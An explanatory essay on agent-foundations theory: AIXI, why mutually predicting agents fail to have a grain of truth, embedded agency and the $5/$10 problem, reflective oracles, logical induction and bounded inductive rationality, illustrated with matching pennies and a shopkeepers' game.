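AIXI treats each possible environment as a program that takes in the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards. A program ℓ bits long starts with a weight of 2^(−ℓ), so a program ten bits shorter than another gets 1,024 times the weight. AIXI discards the programs that don't fit what it observes, calculates each plan's weighted average reward across the rest, and takes the first step of the best plan.

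Every environment on AIXI's list is computable, but no computer can run AIXI itself. As Demski and Garrabrant explain in *Embedded Agency* (2019), using this list doesn't require assuming that the world is computable. In the long run, AIXI's predictions will be almost as good as those of any computable predictor, whatever the world is like. But the known guarantees about its *actions* require the true environment to be on the list.

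### Why two predictors cannot both succeed

In matching pennies, Ann and Bob each show one side of a coin. Ann wins if the sides match, and Bob wins if they differ, so each wants to do something the other doesn't expect. They can't both predict each other perfectly and act on their predictions. If Ann predicts that Bob will show heads, she will show heads, but if Bob predicts that, he will show tails, and so on.

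Perfect prediction is a lot to ask for, but the same problem arises if Ann only has to *learn* to predict Bob over many rounds:

1. Ann has a list of strategies that Bob might be using, each of which determines what he shows after any series of past rounds. She gives each one some probability and always shows the side she thinks Bob is more likely to show.
2. Suppose a computer can work out Ann's choices. Bob can then run the same program before each round and show the opposite side. His strategy is therefore computable too, and Ann loses every round.
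3. Suppose Bob's strategy is on Ann's list with a probability of one in a million. Whenever she loses, the strategies that predicted the wrong side held at least half the remaining weight, and she discards them. The remaining weight can't fall below one in a million, because Bob's real strategy always survives. So she can lose at most 19 rounds.
4. But she loses every round, so Bob's strategy can't be on her list.

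If Ann's list includes every computable strategy, the assumption in step 2 must be false, and no computer can work out her choices. An agent that can learn to predict every computable opponent is therefore uncomputable, and its list leaves out opponents as powerful as it is. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) notes that AIXI's list likewise excludes any environment containing another AIXI, so two AIXIs are not guaranteed to learn to predict each other.

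Adding the missing strategy to the list doesn't help, because once Ann considers it, her own choices change, and so does the strategy of an opponent who predicts her. Meulemans and colleagues conclude that the list must already contain the best strategies of agents who use it.

For a single learner, the assumption that the truth is among its hypotheses may be unrealistic but is usually consistent. Demski and Garrabrant point out that with several agents the assumption may be inconsistent. They compare this to mapping a road that is still under construction, when the builders will see the map and then build the road somewhere else.

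### Agents inside their environment

Demski and Garrabrant use two characters to explain what is special about AIXI. Alexei is playing a video game, which he sees only through the screen and affects only through the controller. He can hold in his head every game he might be playing. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world, is made of the same kind of parts, may meet copies of herself, and can alter the way she thinks. Demski and Garrabrant call agents like Emmy *embedded*.

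For Alexei, the game is a function from button presses to results, so he can compare the results and choose. Savage's cook can do the same with her table. But Emmy's choice is a fact about her world, and she may be able to predict it.

This causes trouble even in an easy decision. Suppose an agent can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill and knows that it will take the $10, so the probability of taking the $5 is zero. If the agent values each option by averaging over the worlds in which it takes that option, the value of taking the $5 is 0/0, which is undefined.

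An agent that relies on proofs may even take the $5. Suppose it knows its own program, which takes the $5 if it finds a proof that this pays more and otherwise takes the $10. Now consider this statement:

*If the agent takes the $5, it gets $5, and if it takes the $10, it gets nothing.*

If the agent found a proof of this statement, it would take the $5, which would make the first half true. The second half would also be true, because logic counts an if-statement as true when its condition is false. So a proof of the statement would make it true. The logician Martin Löb showed that if one can prove that a proof of some statement would make it true, one can prove the statement itself. An agent that searches long enough will therefore find the proof and take the $5.

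People easily take the $10, which Demski and Garrabrant see as a sign that human decision-making involves something the formal models lack. Making the agent slightly unsure of what it will do isn't enough to solve the problem. For example, an agent may think it would turn right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. It will then expect turning right to go badly, so it will always turn left.

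### Randomising where prediction would be contradictory

In the theory of computation, an *oracle* is an imaginary device that answers questions no program can settle. In 2015 Benya Fallenstein and colleagues introduced *reflective oracles*, which answer questions about programs that can consult the same oracle. Each question has the form "Is the probability that this program outputs heads greater than p?" The oracle must answer yes if the probability is greater than p and no if it is less. If the probability equals p, it may answer at random.

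Suppose Ann and Bob both consult a reflective oracle. Ann asks whether Bob's chance of showing heads is above 1/2, and shows heads if the answer is yes. Bob asks the same about Ann, and shows tails if the answer is yes.

| Bob's chance of heads | Ann shows | Bob therefore shows | Consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| above 1/2 | heads | tails | no |
| below 1/2 | tails | heads | no |
| exactly 1/2 | heads half the time | heads half the time | yes |

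The only consistent solution is for the oracle to answer both questions by tossing a fair coin. Each player then shows heads half the time, and neither can do better by changing strategy alone. Game theorists call this a *Nash equilibrium*.

The oracle both reports and influences what the players will do. Suppose Ann now wins $3 if both coins show heads but only $1 if both show tails. She should show heads if Bob's chance of heads is above 1/4, so she asks about 1/4 instead of 1/2. The only consistent solution is for Bob to show heads a quarter of the time. For this to happen, the oracle has to answer yes to Bob's question three times out of four, although Ann's chance of heads is still 1/2 and Bob's payoffs haven't changed.

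In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues use reflective oracles to build a class of strategies with a grain of truth. The class contains every computable strategy and the best strategies for agents who are uncertain which strategy in the class their opponents are using. In 1993, the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer posed the problem of finding a large class like this. Wyeth and colleagues say that an earlier version of the work, from 2016, did not fully solve it.

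Bayesian players who know the game and repeat it forever provably end up playing almost as they would in a near-equilibrium. In matching pennies, players who care mainly about the current round end up showing heads about half the time. Players don't have to start with an equilibrium strategy. For example, a player who has often seen her opponent choose rock in rock-paper-scissors can start with paper.

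Players who don't know the game may think it too dangerous to explore. Wyeth and colleagues therefore have them use *Thompson sampling*, in which a player picks a hypothesis at random according to its current probability, acts for a while as if it were true, and then picks again. With this method, the probability that each player's strategy is close to the best response approaches one.

### What the oracle still assumes

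No computer can be a reflective oracle, but some reflective oracles are *limit-computable*, meaning a program can produce a series of guesses that approach the right answer. A player who has to move now must rely on the latest guess, and in general nobody can tell how close it is.

The players also have to share one oracle. Suppose Ann and Bob have quarrelled and want to avoid each other. Each asks an oracle whether the other is more likely than not to go to the café, and goes if the answer is no. One consistent solution is that Ann goes and Bob stays away, and another is the reverse. If Ann's oracle follows the first solution and Bob's follows the second, both will go to the café. Wyeth and colleagues admit that the assumption of a shared oracle is hard to justify. They suggest that the assumption may be more reasonable for members of a common culture, or for an agent predicting itself.

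The results also depend on exact ties, because Ann randomises only if heads and tails are worth exactly the same to her. Dean Foster and Peyton Young showed in 2001 that shifting every payoff in a game like this by a tiny random amount almost always removes such ties, and rational players then fail to learn to predict each other. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their framework doesn't allow shifts by arbitrary amounts, and that the oracle influences the players' beliefs enough to make the ties exact. This avoids a contradiction with Foster and Young's theorem, but it makes the results depend even more on the oracle.

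### Learning from one's own choices

AIXI predicts its environment but not itself. Meulemans and colleagues describe agents whose hypotheses are *universes*, each containing the agent and its environment. Such an agent predicts its own actions as well as its observations, so its actions can give it evidence about other agents that reason as it does.

The two shopkeepers earn $3 each if both send customers to each other and $1 each if neither does. If only one sends customers, that one earns nothing and the other earns $5. Suppose they meet only once, and each thinks that, whichever choice they make, the other will make the same one with probability q. Each then expects to earn 3q dollars by sending customers and q + 5(1 − q), or 5 − 4q, dollars by sending none. Sending customers is better if q is above 5/7, or about 71%.

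This reasoning treats one shopkeeper's choice as evidence about the other, even though the choice has no effect on her. Causal decision theorists reject it because sending no customers earns more whatever the other shopkeeper does. Meulemans and colleagues adopt it partly because it makes new kinds of cooperation possible and partly because it suits current AI models, which predict what comes next without separating causes from evidence.

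One remedy is to require the agent to give nonzero probability to every action it could take, so that every option's value is defined. This prevents the 0/0 in the choice between the two bills, but the resulting values may still not be sensible, as the cosmic ray example shows.

They prove that these agents can have a grain of truth with either reflective oracles or a new device called a *reflective universal inductor*, which answers questions about the forecasts of one shared predictor. When a program might run forever without producing an output, a reflective oracle assigns the missing probability arbitrarily, while the new device leaves it unassigned. With the new device, however, all agents must start with the same prior, and each can consult it only a limited number of times per action, so they can plan only a fixed number of steps ahead.

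### Hacking's proposal

Reflective oracles make agents consistent by giving them abilities that no machine has. A more realistic approach is to drop the assumption of logical omniscience. Hacking proposed a way to do this in 1967. Savage's agent must assign zero probability to anything logically impossible. Hacking required this only for what the agent *knows* to be impossible, and he did not assume that people know everything that follows from what they know.

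Someone who hasn't calculated the ten-thousandth digit of π may give each possible value a probability of 10%. A bookmaker who has calculated it could take her money, but that wouldn't make her irrational, any more than losing to a bookmaker who already knows the result of a horse race would. She would be irrational if she gave each digit 12%, because she knows that exactly one is right. If she paid 12 cents per digit for tickets that pay $1 if correct, she would spend $1.20 to win $1.

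Now suppose she pays 60 cents for a ticket that wins $1 if 221 is prime, and 50 cents for one that wins $1 if some whole number from 2 to 14 divides 221. Exactly one of these tickets must win, because any number below 225 that isn't prime has a divisor in this range, so she is certain to lose 10 cents. But she may not have realised this fact about divisors, and on Hacking's proposal she is irrational only once she knows it.

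This seems right about what one can fairly criticise her for, but Hacking's requirement is weak. Someone who never studies mathematics can meet it forever, and it doesn't specify how the probabilities of someone who does study should change as she learns.

### A market in unproved claims

Scott Garrabrant and co-authors added a standard for learning in *Logical Induction* (2016). They imagine a market in tickets that each pay $1 if some mathematical claim is true. The price of a ticket is the agent's probability for the claim. Every day, a slow and reliable process proves a few more theorems, and a computer sets new prices. The traders are programs whose running time can grow only polynomially with the number of days.

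A trader *exploits* the market if its possible gains grow without limit while its possible losses never exceed some fixed amount. The agent is a *logical inductor* if no efficient trader can exploit its prices.

Suppose that on day n the market begins selling tickets that pay $1 if digit number 10ⁿ of π is a 7. The traders soon have no time to compute these digits, although the slow process eventually settles each ticket. If the price stayed at 15 cents, a trader could start with $1 and put a tenth of its money into each bet against a 7, waiting for one bet to be settled before making the next. Each bet costs 85 cents and pays $1 if the digit is not a 7. If 100 of the first 1,000 digits it bets on are 7s, the trader will end up with about $180. It can never lose more than its original dollar, and its winnings keep growing, so the price can't stay at 15 cents. In the long run it has to approach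 10 cents.

This assumes that no efficient trader can distinguish these digits from random ones. Mathematicians expect this, but nobody has proved even that a tenth of all the digits of π are 7s.

The same reasoning applies to other patterns. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) explains that a trader can profit from any pattern that can be recognised efficiently, until the prices reflect it. Suppose a program would take centuries to run on each of a series of inputs, but a short argument shows that it always outputs an even number. The market will price tickets on "even" at nearly $1 long before anyone could finish running the program.

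A logical inductor can also price claims about its own prices, such as "Today's price of this ticket is below 50 cents." Traders should buy the ticket if its price is clearly below 50 cents, because the claim is then true, and sell if the price is clearly above, because the claim is then false. The price therefore approaches 50 cents, much as a reflective oracle resolves a contradiction by answering at random.

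### The cost of setting the prices

Unlike AIXI, a logical inductor can run on an ordinary computer. The algorithm in *Logical Induction* simulates more traders each day, limits how much each can lose, and searches for prices at which their combined orders would earn almost nothing, whatever the answers to the open questions. Such prices exist because the rules require traders to change their orders gradually as a price changes.

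However, the algorithm is far too slow to use. It finds prices by brute force, and the number of combinations of prices it may have to check grows exponentially with the number of claims. With 20 claims priced to the nearest cent, there are about 10⁴⁰ possible combinations. Computing the market's prices therefore takes much more time than running the traders that those prices are meant to guard against.

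Most of what *Logical Induction* proves holds only in the limit. Each price settles over time, and the final prices obey all the laws of probability. The price of every provable claim approaches $1, and the price of every disprovable claim approaches zero. But there is no general way to calculate how long a given claim will take.

### From beliefs to choices

An agent can't work out what to do from accurate prices alone, because it never finds out what the options it rejected would have brought. An agent that always takes the $5 gets no evidence about what would happen if it took the $10.

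*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) therefore proposes that agents test hypotheses by following their recommendations. Each hypothesis is an efficient program that outputs a recommended option and a promised reward. Roughly speaking, a rational agent tests each hypothesis infinitely often and follows those whose recommendations yield the high rewards promised.

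One way to build such an agent is to hold an auction before each decision. Every hypothesis gets a small allowance and bids the reward it predicts. The highest bidder chooses the option, pays its bid, and receives the actual reward, so a hypothesis that predicts too much reward runs out of money.

Suppose the agent can choose each day between 40 cents and a ticket that pays ten cents times some remote digit of π. If the digits behave like random ones, the ticket is worth 45 cents on average. The agent considers three hypotheses:

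- One always takes the 40 cents and promises 40 cents.
- One always takes the ticket and promises 44 cents.
- One always takes the ticket and promises 60 cents.

The third hypothesis wins at first but loses about 15 cents a day, so an allowance of $3 lasts it about 20 days. The second then outbids the first and makes a small profit. Bad luck could still use up the second's allowance, so the agent keeps adding small amounts to every allowance. These additions also make the agent keep testing every hypothesis from time to time.

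The auction also solves the problem of the two bills if the agent faces it repeatedly. A hypothesis that recommends the $10 bill and promises $9 will outbid one that recommends the $5 bill and promises $5. The agent then follows the winning recommendation and gets $10, regardless of what it could have proved beforehand. But testing every hypothesis is dangerous when mistakes are irreversible.

When several such agents interact, many outcomes are possible. Oesterheld and colleagues prove a version of the *folk theorem* from game theory. Roughly, the agents can settle on any pattern of behaviour that gives each of them more than it could guarantee on its own. If both shopkeepers reason this way, they may end up sending customers every week and earning $3 each. But they may also send customers only one week in ten and earn an average of $1.20 each, because that is still more than the $1 each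 could guarantee herself by sending none.

### Limit guarantees and a single decision

The guarantee in *Logical Induction* concerns the infinite future, so it may be of little use to someone who has to bet on a digit of π tomorrow. The paper itself shows that a logical inductor remains one even if its prices are changed on finitely many days. It could therefore price every ticket at 99 cents for the first billion days and still meet the standard. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a survey of open research problems, adds that the theory gives no upper limit on what a bounded reasoner can do and no useful estimate of how much computation such a reasoner needs for a given task.

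Demski and Garrabrant reply to a related complaint about idealised models in general by saying that a theorist may study a model nobody would ever run in order to understand something that also matters for models people can run. This is a fair defence of the research. A standard that holds only in the limit can still rule out some designs, such as one that never stops paying 15 cents for a one-in-ten chance. But it gives someone who has to bet tomorrow no reason to trust the current price.

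A better reply is that particular algorithms can have guarantees that hold after a finite time, like the regret bounds for a panel of experts. In the auction, the hypotheses can't lose more than their allowances. If these add up to $300 over 10,000 days, the agent's average reward is at most 3 cents a day below the average winning promise. This guarantee covers only the average, not any particular day.

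An agent can only apply an average to a single decision by treating the decision as part of a series. Someone betting on the ten-thousandth digit of π can treat it as one of many remote digits and give each possible value a probability of 10%. She can also treat it as one of many facts she could look up in a minute, in which case she should check before betting. An agent that has learned from both series still has to decide which to follow.
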